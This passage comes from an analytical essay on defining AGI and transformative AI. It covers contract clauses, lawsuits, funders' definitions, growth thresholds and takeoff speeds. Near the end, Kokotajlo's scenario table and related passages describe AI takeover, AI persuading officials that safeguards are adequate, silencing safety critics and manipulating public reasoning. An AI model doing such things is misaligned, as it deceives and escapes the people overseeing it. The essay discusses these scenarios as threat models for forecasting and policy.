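The panel protected Microsoft against a premature declaration but offered no protection against a late one or none at all, because under the announced procedure the experts had nothing to verify until OpenAI declared AGI. Fletcher and Khan suspect that such a threshold rewards postponement and vagueness about what systems can do. That seems right for Microsoft, which kept receiving payments as long as nobody declared AGI. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, at least with regard to the payments.

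On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement the same day to reassure people that their deal still stood. In it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the contractual definition of AGI "remains the same" but did not give the definition. The public knew the Charter's wording and the reported $100 billion figure, but could not tell which the experts would apply.

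### The April 2026 amendment

Two months later, on 27 April, the companies announced that OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026), so the payments no longer depended on the definition of AGI.

The announcement does not mention AGI, so the end of the clause is an inference, though a strong one. Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both drew it the same day. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* described the phrase a little more cautiously, as an "apparent reference" to the clause. The status of the rights to confidential research methods is unclear, because the October terms tied them to AGI and the April announcement leaves them out.

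The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, relying on The Information, reports that OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud led to the negotiations, because Microsoft thought this might breach their contract. The change had little to do with how close anyone was to AGI. Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft, reportedly settled the terms. Nadella had proposed a test of AGI based on economic growth.

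OpenAI gained a cap on its payments to Microsoft and the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider. In return, it gave up the chance to end the payments early by declaring AGI. Microsoft lost its exclusive licence but no longer had to worry about such a declaration. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share (20 percent, according to The Decoder) of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models.

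### What a contract needs from a definition

A scientific definition of AGI can allow for degrees. Hendrycks and colleagues can publish a score, and other researchers can dispute its weights, without any deadline for settling the matter. But a contract that ends payments at AGI needs a date on which AGI was reached. It also needs somebody whose finding both companies will accept and, since billions of dollars depend on the answer, a test that neither company can easily bias in its own favour.

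When OpenAI's board made the decision, there would have been a clear date, the day of the vote, but the board was hardly neutral.

A test based on actual profits would have been easier to verify, because auditors could check the total and identify the year in which it passed $100 billion. But OpenAI could have reached that total sooner by cutting its research budget. The reported wording avoids this problem by referring to the ability to generate profits, whether or not they are earned. Auditors cannot check potential profits, however, so the companies would have had to rely on forecasts, with OpenAI producing an optimistic one and Microsoft a pessimistic one.

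An expert panel would have been more neutral than OpenAI's board, but it would still have needed a standard for judging whether AGI had been reached. If the experts had used the Charter's wording, they would have had to settle everything it leaves open, including whether to count jobs, hours or wages. That choice alone could have decided the result, so whichever company lost would have had good grounds to complain.

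The terms of April 2026 avoid these problems because they depend on dates and a payment cap, not on a measurement of AI. It is easy to verify that 2030 has ended or that total payments have reached the cap, and neither company can make the 2032 date come sooner.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 29 February 2024. He wanted the court to consider whether OpenAI had already reached AGI. *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), as reproduced by HackerNoon, alleges that OpenAI had "reached the threshold of AGI" and then kept the technology closed for private gain, although it was supposed to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. By OpenAI's own account of the terms, Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so it would not cover GPT-4 if GPT-4 was AGI.

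As evidence, the complaint quoted Microsoft's scientists, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early version of an AGI system. They had also described it as "yet still incomplete", which weakens the quotation as evidence. Fletcher and Khan report that a later filing extended the claim to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

Whether Musk's claim is plausible depends on the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues would put these models at their lowest level of AGI, which gives his claim some support. But his case is very weak under the Charter's definition, which the 2019 contract used. Even on GDPval's desk tasks, GPT-4o seldom matched the human experts.

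By the time the case went to trial in federal court in spring 2026, it was mostly about whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donations for a charity's purpose. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyers argued that his $38 million in donations had created such a trust and that OpenAI breached it by turning to profit. AGI came up constantly because it is in OpenAI's mission, but The Information found that people at the trial avoided discussing it directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

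On 18 May an advisory jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had brought these claims too late, and the judge adopted the finding two days later. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account of the case, explains that under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found the claims late. They therefore never considered whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

Musk asked for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal at once. When Mondaq's account appeared, after 10 August, the court had not granted one and he had not appealed. A second phase was under way on claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, although the judge had expressed doubts about them because competition in AI is fierce. These claims concern exclusive licences, computing and limits on investors, and the court can decide them without ruling on whether any model is AGI.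 A court-appointed mediator was also trying to settle the whole dispute.

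## Transformative AI, defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution

A charity deciding what to fund needs to know how much difference AI could make and roughly when, not the exact date on which a company reached AGI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, adopted the term "transformative AI" for this purpose. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still uses the term. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes its offer of $10–30 million for work on global health and wellbeing "in an Era of Transformative AI".

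### Why a funder wanted the term

Open Philanthropy compared causes partly by their importance, meaning how many people each one affects and how deeply. It was willing to back projects that were unlikely to succeed if the impact of success would be large enough, so it looked at the greatest impact a cause could conceivably have. In American policy, for example, it had considered reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

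In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016), who helped found Open Philanthropy, proposed comparing some causes with the most significant developments in history. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions for this comparison. He expected most causes to fall far short of them, but thought there was a serious possibility that AI would not.

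Existing terms did not suit a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky considered superintelligence, AGI (in Wikipedia's sense of a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can) and Müller and Bostrom's high-level machine intelligence, which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. All three terms compare machines with people, but an AI might change the world without meeting any of these definitions. A system that could only read scientific papers, suggest hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

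Karnofsky wanted a term that covered such systems for two reasons. Work on their risks and benefits might deserve funding even if these differed from those of a superintelligence. The breadth of the term also affected his forecast, because AI is more likely to become transformative if there are many ways it could do so. He estimated a probability of at least 10 percent that transformative AI would be developed within 20 years.

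### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition is based purely on effects, so an AI qualifies only if the transition happens.

Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a detailed definition with three parts. An AI that fits any one of them is transformative.

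| Part | What the AI must be able to do | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientists | All the work that human scientists would do to develop some new technology, without human help | People come to see that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions |
| AI workers | The tasks that made up most full-time jobs in the world in 2016, or over half of world wages, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people | Nothing |
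| AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons | Nothing specific | The technology is itself the main driver of such a transition |

The part about AI workers is a work-based definition, and it is more careful than the one in OpenAI's Charter. It fixes a base year, so an AI can't stop qualifying by making its own work cheap. It also allows either jobs or wages as the unit, so an AI able to do only well-paid work could qualify. The part about AI-centred technology is effect-based. The part about AI scientists combines an ability with an effect but, read literally, doesn't require the AI to contribute to that effect. An AI that could have developed the technology would still seem to qualify if humans developed it without the AI's help.

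Karnofsky says neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that meets the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one too. He expected AI that could do most jobs to be enough for a major economic transformation, and to far surpass humans in some fields. The forecast is plausible, but if it is wrong, the AI would meet the detailed definition and not the rough one.

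### How large a change is "comparable"?

Most readers thought Open Philanthropy meant something much smaller by "transformative AI" than it did. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser suspects this was partly because consultants and politicians were already talking about a "fourth industrial revolution", usually meaning a more modest change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and wellbeing across recorded history. In these charts, the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the two world wars, or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

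Other writers made the confusion worse by using "transformative AI" differently. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) collected four definitions. One refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining what counts as radical. Another is so broad that it covers any AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. The White House was already claiming in 2018 that AI was "quickly transforming American life". A minister who heard that transformative AI might arrive within ten years could have taken this to mean better office software or the end of most paid work.

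Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguished three levels of change to remove this ambiguity. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Electricity meets this condition because so many people would die if hospitals and trade lost it. The levels differ in breadth (how many areas of life change) and extremity (how large the change is).

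| Level | Breadth and extremity | Historical comparison | How AI might get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Mainly one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance, swarms of armed drones |
| Transformative AI | Most important areas of life, probably with a general rise in productivity | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate by talking to them, automated decision-making |
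| Radically transformative AI | As broad, and extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress and wellbeing | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that does most economically relevant tasks, or much of science |

The levels are useful because people can agree that AI will be as important as electricity and still disagree about whether it will be as important as the Industrial Revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that AI of around 2020 might reach the lowest level through wider use, without further technical progress.

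The names of the levels add another ambiguity. Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to their top level, but they give that name to the middle one. The lowest level also seems too easy to reach. One of their examples of a technology that society can't easily abandon is the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived for about 140 years although many people think it is poorly designed. An AI that made something equally minor hard to abandon would apparently be narrowly transformative, because that level sets no minimum size for the change.

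They also give no figure for how extreme a change must be at the top level, and suggest that economists could help make this more objective. Other researchers have used growth rates as thresholds.

### The Future Fund's definition of AGI

Karnofsky avoided the term "AGI" because he wanted to talk about effects. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, kept the term but defined AGI by its effects. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) offered up to $1.5 million for essays that changed the fund's mind about AI. Nick Beckstead's starting estimates included a 20 percent probability that somebody would develop AGI by 2043. An essay that moved this figure down to 10 percent or up to 45 percent would win $500,000.

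The announcement defines AGI by comparison with an imaginary world in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor". In that world, some computer program can do any job a human can do for $25 an hour or less, though different jobs may need different programs. Some companies consist entirely of AI managers and AI workers. The announcement counts AGI as developed if real AI systems "power a comparably profound transformation (in economic terms or otherwise)" to the one that would occur in that world.

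So the real systems don't have to replace all workers, as long as they change the world as much as replacing all workers would. Beckstead and colleagues thought that AI that automated science and technology would probably qualify. They also warned against relying on gross world product, because it might stop being informative if events got strange enough. For example, human extinction would automatically count as a large enough transformation, but it would hardly show up as economic growth.

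One weakness of this definition is that nobody knows how large the imaginary transformation would be. The fund guessed "pretty large" but let contestants make their own assumptions. As a result, people who expect less from full automation have to accept sooner that AGI has arrived. Suppose one contestant thinks that replacing all human labour would double world output within a decade, and another thinks it would multiply output by ten. If real AI then triples output, only the first contestant has to say that AGI has arrived.

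### The virus objection

In the comments below the announcement, a reader named finnhambly described a person who uses AI to design a virus that wipes out humanity, which the person could not have done without the AI. The AI would count as AGI under the definition, because an AI system arguably powered the catastrophe and extinction automatically qualifies. But finnhambly thought it should not count, since the scenario involved only narrow AI and a human.

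Beckstead agreed and admitted that he had not expressed the point perfectly. He would probably count the virus as a case of AGI if the AI had formed the intention itself and then developed and released the virus without human direction. This would hold even if the AI could not yet produce as much as full automation would.

This substantially changes the definition. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so the effect can't distinguish them. Beckstead was relying on whether the AI had acted on its own, a condition the announcement did not include. In the same comment, finnhambly thought that a company in which people and many narrow AI tools together transform the economy should not count either, but Beckstead's reply dealt only with the virus.

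With so much money available, contestants also had a reason to exploit loose wording. A commenter called TruePath pointed out that if militaries widely used AI, it would play some part in almost any nuclear war, so an essay could blame AI for wars that would have happened anyway. He said he would include such arguments in any entry he wrote unless the fund clarified the rules.

The fund probably never paid any of the prizes. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and the fund's staff resigned. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest the next year, with $225,000 in prizes and nearly the same questions, but a different definition of AGI. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at about human cost or less.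 Under this work-based definition, the program that helped design the virus is clearly not AGI. They called AGI "notoriously thorny" to define and also accepted essays about transformative AI.

### Four test cases

The table applies four of these definitions to difficult cases. "Top level" means Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's radically transformative AI.

| Case | Karnofsky, rough | Karnofsky, detailed | Top level | Future Fund |
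|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI transforms the world | Yes | Not always | Yes | Yes, if the change is large enough |
| General AI exists but nobody uses it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Governments ban general AI after somebody builds it | No | Yes | Unclear | No |
| AI is one of several causes of a transformation | Unclear | If AI is the main driver | Unclear | Unclear |

Suppose a narrow AI program can only predict the properties of materials. Chemists use it to find a material for solar panels that makes energy almost free, and within a few decades life has changed as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution. The program meets Karnofsky's rough definition. It does not meet his detailed one, because it could not have replaced the chemists, it can't do most jobs, and a solar panel is not an AI-centred technology. Under the Future Fund's wording, the program could be AGI even though its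 abilities are much narrower than a person's.

**General AI that nobody uses.** Suppose again that a company never releases its general AI, which could do nearly any job for less than a human would cost. The AI meets the detailed definition. It also reaches Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top level, since they define every level by an AI's "potential" to cause change. It meets the rough definition and the Future Fund's only if its mere existence changes the world, which is possible. Nuclear weapons have shaped relations between great powers for decades, though nobody has used one in war since 1945. Similarly, a government might behave very differently if it knew that a rival had such an AI in storage.

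**General AI that is banned.** If governments ban the AI after somebody has built it, its abilities stay the same, so it still meets Karnofsky's detailed definition. It is unclear whether it still has the potential to transform society, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone don't specify whether "potential" means what the technology could do if people were free to use it or what could happen given the ban.

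If the ban comes before anybody builds the AI, no definition is met, but the possibility still affects forecasts. When Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, asked whether the Future Fund's probabilities assumed that no major policy would slow AI down, Beckstead replied that they did not. His 20 percent therefore had to allow for bans as well as technical failure. A forecaster using an effect-based definition also has to consider bans on using AI, which don't affect whether Schukraft and Favaloro's definition is met.

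**A transformation with several causes.** Suppose AI and cheap energy arrive in the same decade. Either alone would have raised output from 100 to 120, but together they raise it to 400, because AI uses a lot of power and gives the cheap energy a productive use. Without AI, output would have been 120, so 280 of the 300 units of growth, or 93 percent, depended on AI. The same calculation gives 93 percent for cheap energy. Neither is the "most significant driver" that Karnofsky's detailed definition requires, although the transformation depended on both.

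The Industrial Revolution itself raises this problem. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that historians disagree about how much the steam engine contributed, and that there is no consensus that any single technology has ever caused a change on that scale. The steam engine might not meet the standard we set for AI. They also suggest that AI may be more like a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics, than a single one. This makes it easier for AI to count as the main cause, but partly because we group these technologies under one name. If we did the same with coal, steam engines and textile machines, that cluster would count as the main cause of the Industrial Revolution much more easily than the steam engine alone.

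### Before the effects occur

Defining transformative AI by its effects is awkward for a funder that wants to reduce risks, because by the time the effects are obvious it may be too late to do much about them. Open Philanthropy therefore needed to be able to call AI transformative before it had changed the world.

In a footnote, Muehlhauser says he does not necessarily expect AI's full impact within the next few decades, but thinks there is a decent chance that developments in AI during that time will more or less "lock in" that impact. He compares this to 1810, when the Industrial Revolution may already have been practically guaranteed to transform the world, though most of the transformation was still to come.

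An AI built in 2030 could be transformative in 2030 even if its main effects came in 2050, just as a wound can be fatal from the moment somebody receives it, even if the patient lives for another week. But a doctor who calls a wound fatal is predicting the outcome from experience with many similar wounds. With AI we have at most two similar transitions to learn from, and people living through the early part of either could hardly have known where it would lead.

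It is also hard to say when an outcome becomes locked in. If the Industrial Revolution was inevitable by 1810, a historian could argue that earlier inventions had made it inevitable decades before. A later war or ban could also prevent an outcome that had seemed certain, which would mean it was never locked in.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition requires only the "potential" to transform society, so an AI can qualify without certainty that it will do so. But many technologies might have that potential if enough other things went right, so the term could include too much. The part of Karnofsky's definition about AI workers is the easiest to check early, since researchers could test an AI on the jobs of 2016 before it replaces any workers.

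The choice affects what Open Philanthropy's forecast meant. Muehlhauser restates it as at least a 10 percent chance that somebody will develop transformative AI by 2036. The economy could still look ordinary at the end of 2036 on his account of locking in, even if transformative AI had already arrived.

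## Growth thresholds in research on AI risk

Researchers on AI risk have expressed the comparison with the Industrial Revolution as rates of economic growth. Ajeya Cotra used one such rate to define transformative AI, and Paul Christiano used another to define how suddenly it would arrive.

### Cotra's tenfold acceleration

In 2020, Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, drafted a report on when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. She defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast. Her definition, which Daniel Kokotajlo quotes in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, assumes people use the software "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it".

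When Filan (2021) interviewed her about the report in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she expressed the threshold as a doubling time. The world economy doubles about every 25 years, and with transformative AI it would double every two and a half. Growth would rise from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent.

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within 10 to 20 years. If so, it made sense to fund work with existing machine learning researchers and with the institutions likely to build the technology. If transformative AI was at least 40 years away, Cotra told Filan, projects that take a generation to produce results, such as working with high school students, would become more attractive.

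Lowering the growth threshold from 30 percent to 20 would probably not have changed the advice, because Cotra's estimates of the computing needed to train a transformative model spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

A growth rate also doesn't describe what the software can do, a drawback Cotra acknowledged. To estimate the computing needed, she pictured a virtual worker that could do any remote job about as well, as quickly and as cheaply as a person. She believed such a worker would be enough to cause the acceleration, and that a slightly less capable one might be too. Her forecast therefore depended on something close to a work-based definition, plus an assumption about how such workers would affect growth.

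Cotra's definition concerns an AI's potential effect, because of its wording about profitable use. An AI that a company keeps on its own servers is transformative if releasing it would make the world economy grow at 30 percent a year. But Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, by her colleague Tom Davidson, restates the definition as AI that "drives" growth of about 20 to 30 percent a year, which excludes the unreleased AI.

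Cotra's definition, like Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's, doesn't specify whether to assume that no laws restrict the use of AI, though such laws affect where using it is profitable.

She specified that a transformative model is one that would double the economy within a couple of years if somebody "dropped it into the world today". The date matters because, by the time anyone trains such a model, weaker AI may already have raised growth a great deal, and adding the new model might not raise it another tenfold. Fixing the date keeps the standard from changing, as a base year does for a work-based definition.

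### Christiano's two doublings

Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries and fast if it lasts minutes to days, but it is often unclear what would mark the start or end of a takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

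An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19 percent a year, and one that doubles in a single year grows 100 percent. The name "slow" is misleading because the world economy has never grown at anything like 19 percent a year.

Christiano wanted to clarify a disagreement about what the world will look like shortly before very powerful AI exists. He argued that somebody will first build a slightly worse version with nearly as large an effect, so governments and safety researchers would face the most powerful systems in a world already changing very fast. Other researchers expected the world to look fairly ordinary until one project suddenly gained an overwhelming advantage.

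Christiano thought the best argument against his view was a comparison with chimpanzees, which resemble humans biologically but can't do science. If the slightly weaker AI is like a chimpanzee, it will be almost useless. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for economic usefulness, whereas developers will try to make the weaker AI as useful as they can.

His threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, which can exaggerate small differences. Suppose output grows by 10, 15, 25, 30 and then 100 percent in five successive years. Output grows to 2.06 times its starting level in the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth in the first four years is instead 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent, output grows to only 1.80 times its starting level before it doubles in a single year, so the takeoff counts as fast. People living through these two takeoffs would have fairly similar experiences.

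Unlike Cotra's definition, Christiano's depends on how fast output actually grows. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* objects that governments might keep AI from changing sectors such as housing and medicine, so we could have very strong AI tools for years without much extra growth. It adds that these governments would be unlikely to stop anyone from using the tools for research on AI safety. Safety researchers would then have the help Christiano expected them to have in a slow takeoff, even though output had not doubled.

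### The historical record

More generally, Christiano expected slower doublings of world output to come before faster ones, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The research group AI Impacts looked for past exceptions by searching estimates of world output for any period in which output doubled without having already doubled over a period four times as long.

It found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never previously doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The records are too sparse to be sure, but at the rate of growth just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

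Growth after AD 1300 nearly met the threshold. Output doubled in 300 years and had not doubled in the previous 1,200. The period does not qualify because output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Some of the growth after 1300 was also recovery, because output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

Agriculture began around 9000 BC, within the longer of the two exceptions. So although Karnofsky compared transformative AI to both the agricultural and industrial revolutions, apparently only the agricultural one broke Christiano's pattern. This is weak evidence about AI, partly because the figures for early output are guesses about societies that left no records. Still, it shows that we can't treat the pattern as a law of economic history.

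### When steady progress looks sudden

AI could also improve steadily while world output jumps. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. If the AI part starts very small and grows fast, it barely affects the total until shortly before it dominates.

Christiano answered in the comments that this depends on how fast the AI part of the economy grows, and that the dividing line is roughly a tripling every year. The table shows why, assuming that the rest of the economy produces a constant 100 units and AI output adds to this.

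| Year | AI output if it triples yearly | Total | AI output if it grows fivefold yearly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.05 | 100.05 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 0.3 | 100.3 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 1.3 | 101.3 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 6.7 | 106.7 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 166.7 | 266.7 |

In both cases, total output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. When AI output triples each year, total output almost doubles over the preceding four years, and even 1 percent growth in the rest of the economy would complete the doubling, so the takeoff is slow. When AI output grows fivefold each year, total output rises by only a third over those four years, so the takeoff is fast, even though AI output grows at a constant rate without a breakthrough.

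Christiano thought that the economic output of AI was more than tripling each year when he wrote the comment, but he expected several things to slow the takeoff. People and AI may produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, in which case AI starts to raise output earlier than in the table. AI research also needs computers, so doubling the number of AI researchers would not double the amount of research.

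He had originally given fast takeoff, by his own definition, a 30 percent chance, and in the comment he raised this to 40 to 50 percent. Nearly all of that probability was on cases close to the boundary of his definition. He had also become more confident that change would be gradual, and his estimate of the chance of a really abrupt jump had fallen below 10 percent.

### Goods that become almost free

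Steep falls in price are a problem for the Charter's definition, and they also make world output hard to measure. A commenter on Christiano's post, who admitted having no background in economics, pointed out that the price index statisticians use to adjust output for inflation barely reflects further improvements in goods that are already very cheap.

Suppose people spend $50 of every $100 on goods that AI then makes ten times cheaper, while other prices stay the same. The basket that cost $100 now costs $55, so the same income buys 1.82 baskets. If AI makes those goods 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50, and the income buys almost exactly two. The second AI makes the goods a thousand times more cheaply than the first, but measured output is only 10 percent higher.

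If people also bought a thousand times as many of the cheap goods, measured output would rise enormously at the old prices but very little at up-to-date ones. Whether measured output doubles in four years might therefore depend on how often statistical offices update their weights, which is unrelated to how dangerous or useful the AI is.

### Kokotajlo's case against GDP

Better statistics would not have satisfied Kokotajlo, who was at the Center on Long-Term Risk when he made his case against GDP in 2020. He thought growth was the wrong thing to measure. His argument about forecasts of when AI will arrive has four steps:

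1. What matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be long before any visible disaster.
2. Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and any acceleration of growth. Each requires certain capabilities, and each follows those capabilities after some delay.
3. Nobody has shown that the two sets of capabilities are closely related or that the two delays are similar, so we should not expect the events to coincide.
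4. There are many plausible ways for the point of no return to come first.

He concluded that growth is only loosely connected to what matters. He allowed that the point of no return might come before growth accelerates, at the same time, or years later.

The table lists all his scenarios except a last category for possibilities he hadn't thought of. Cotra defines transformative AI by its potential, so some scenarios in which growth never visibly accelerated would still include it.

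| Scenario | What happens before growth accelerates | Does Cotra's definition already apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden improvement | AI goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well | Yes, or very soon |
| Takeover | AI gains political or military control | Not if politics or war is easier for AI than raising growth |
| Silenced critics | AI persuades officials to ignore warnings about safety | Not necessarily |
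| AI tools in careless hands | A company or government that dismisses the risk uses AI to win the argument | Not necessarily |
| Hoarding | Rival superpowers keep their best AI research off the market | Yes |
| Mass persuasion | AI damages public reasoning so badly that people can't solve safety problems | Not necessarily |
| Easy catastrophe | AI makes it possible to destroy civilisation before it makes anyone much richer | Not necessarily |
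| Rapid succession | Much more dangerous AI appears before older AI has had time to raise growth | Yes |

Kokotajlo's objection is therefore stronger against Christiano's definition than against Cotra's, because delays in deployment affect only Christiano's. But Cotra's definition also fails if dangerous abilities come earlier than those that raise growth, or are useful at a higher price. As Kokotajlo points out, replacing workers throughout the economy requires AI that is cheaper than people, whereas one AI that secretly controlled a political faction could be worth running at a million dollars a day.

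He similarly suggested judging the speed of takeoff by five features of the period before the point of no return: whether there are smaller failures to learn from, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are close to the lead, and how strange the world has become. He considered a takeoff slower the more of these features were present.

Under Christiano's definition, a takeoff can count as fast even when people had plenty of warning. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, weaker AI earns its makers fortunes and alarms everyone, but companies need years to put it to use around the world. Economic growth then jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent.

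In the other example, a government takes over the country's computing centres and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. This is too expensive to change the economy much, but the AGI is clever enough to persuade officials that their safeguards are adequate, and the point of no return passes quickly. Costs come down only later, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's definition, although the gradual growth comes too late to matter.

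### Replies to Kokotajlo

One objection is that growth is easy to measure, while nobody can observe the point of no return. Kokotajlo still preferred the point of no return, despite its vague definition, because he thought growth was a precise measure of the wrong thing. He accepted that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better measure than growth, since investors can react years before output changes.

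A more serious reply is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some of the useful ones should come first. Kokotajlo answered that speeding up growth might require automating about 30 percent of human tasks, and that those tasks could well include enough to make at least one point of no return possible. That is a reasonable guess, but the 30 percent figure is his own illustration, and his argument shows only that the dangerous abilities could come before faster growth.

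Commenters also disputed Kokotajlo's use of history. He had argued that Europeans dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850, so if AI follows the same course, the decisive events will come before the growth. Christiano replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by 1700. The United Kingdom's population, for example, grew by 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo agreed that the historical case supported him less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced country is a better measure than world output.

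Another commenter strengthened his argument with the work of the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who describe how technologies such as the steam engine and the computer required costly reorganisation, which can reduce output at first. If AI follows this pattern, growth might fall just as AI becomes important.

Kokotajlo later reviewed his own post and stood by it. He wrote, more definitely than before, that the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerates and that most of the risk lies in such cases. He also reported that Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano expected AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation and raise growth before a much better one existed. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expected growth of around 5 percent a year until AI suddenly killed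 everyone, in which case neither Cotra's growth rate nor Christiano's would appear in the statistics.

How much this matters depends on how the threshold is used. A funder choosing between projects for the next decade and the next generation can tolerate an error of several years. But a government that waits for growth to accelerate before regulating AI could act after the point of no return, and by Kokotajlo's argument it would have no way to tell whether that point had passed.

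### What researchers measure now

Recent work on AI risk mostly measures progress in AI development rather than economic growth. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecasts when AI will be able to take over coding, using trends in the length of the coding tasks it can complete. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) examines whether AI that does AI research would make software improve faster and faster. Better AI would speed up the research, but each further improvement would be harder to find. The paper concludes from past data that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which makes an acceleration more likely.

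In a later report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson considered measuring takeoff by the time growth takes to rise from 5 to 30 percent a year, but decided against it because bottlenecks could delay or limit AI's effect on output. Instead he counted the years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. His median estimate was about three years.

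This measure of potential is based on work, but it can be expressed in money. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it pays for labour, so automating a fifth of that work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

Cotra has proposed two replacements for world output as a measure. One, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. It counts how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists. Some people expect centuries' worth within months, while many sceptics expect only a modest improvement. Cotra still considers world output important, but thinks it adds complications that her argument doesn't need.

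In her other replacement, proposed in *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) says the milestone to forecast is the first AI population that could keep itself going and make more copies of itself if every human died. It would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings for the chips. She thinks such a population could exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

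The milestone suits her interest in whether AI could take over the world, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But she concedes in Planned Obsolescence that AI might take control while still depending on people for physical work, so nobody should wait for the milestone before taking precautions.

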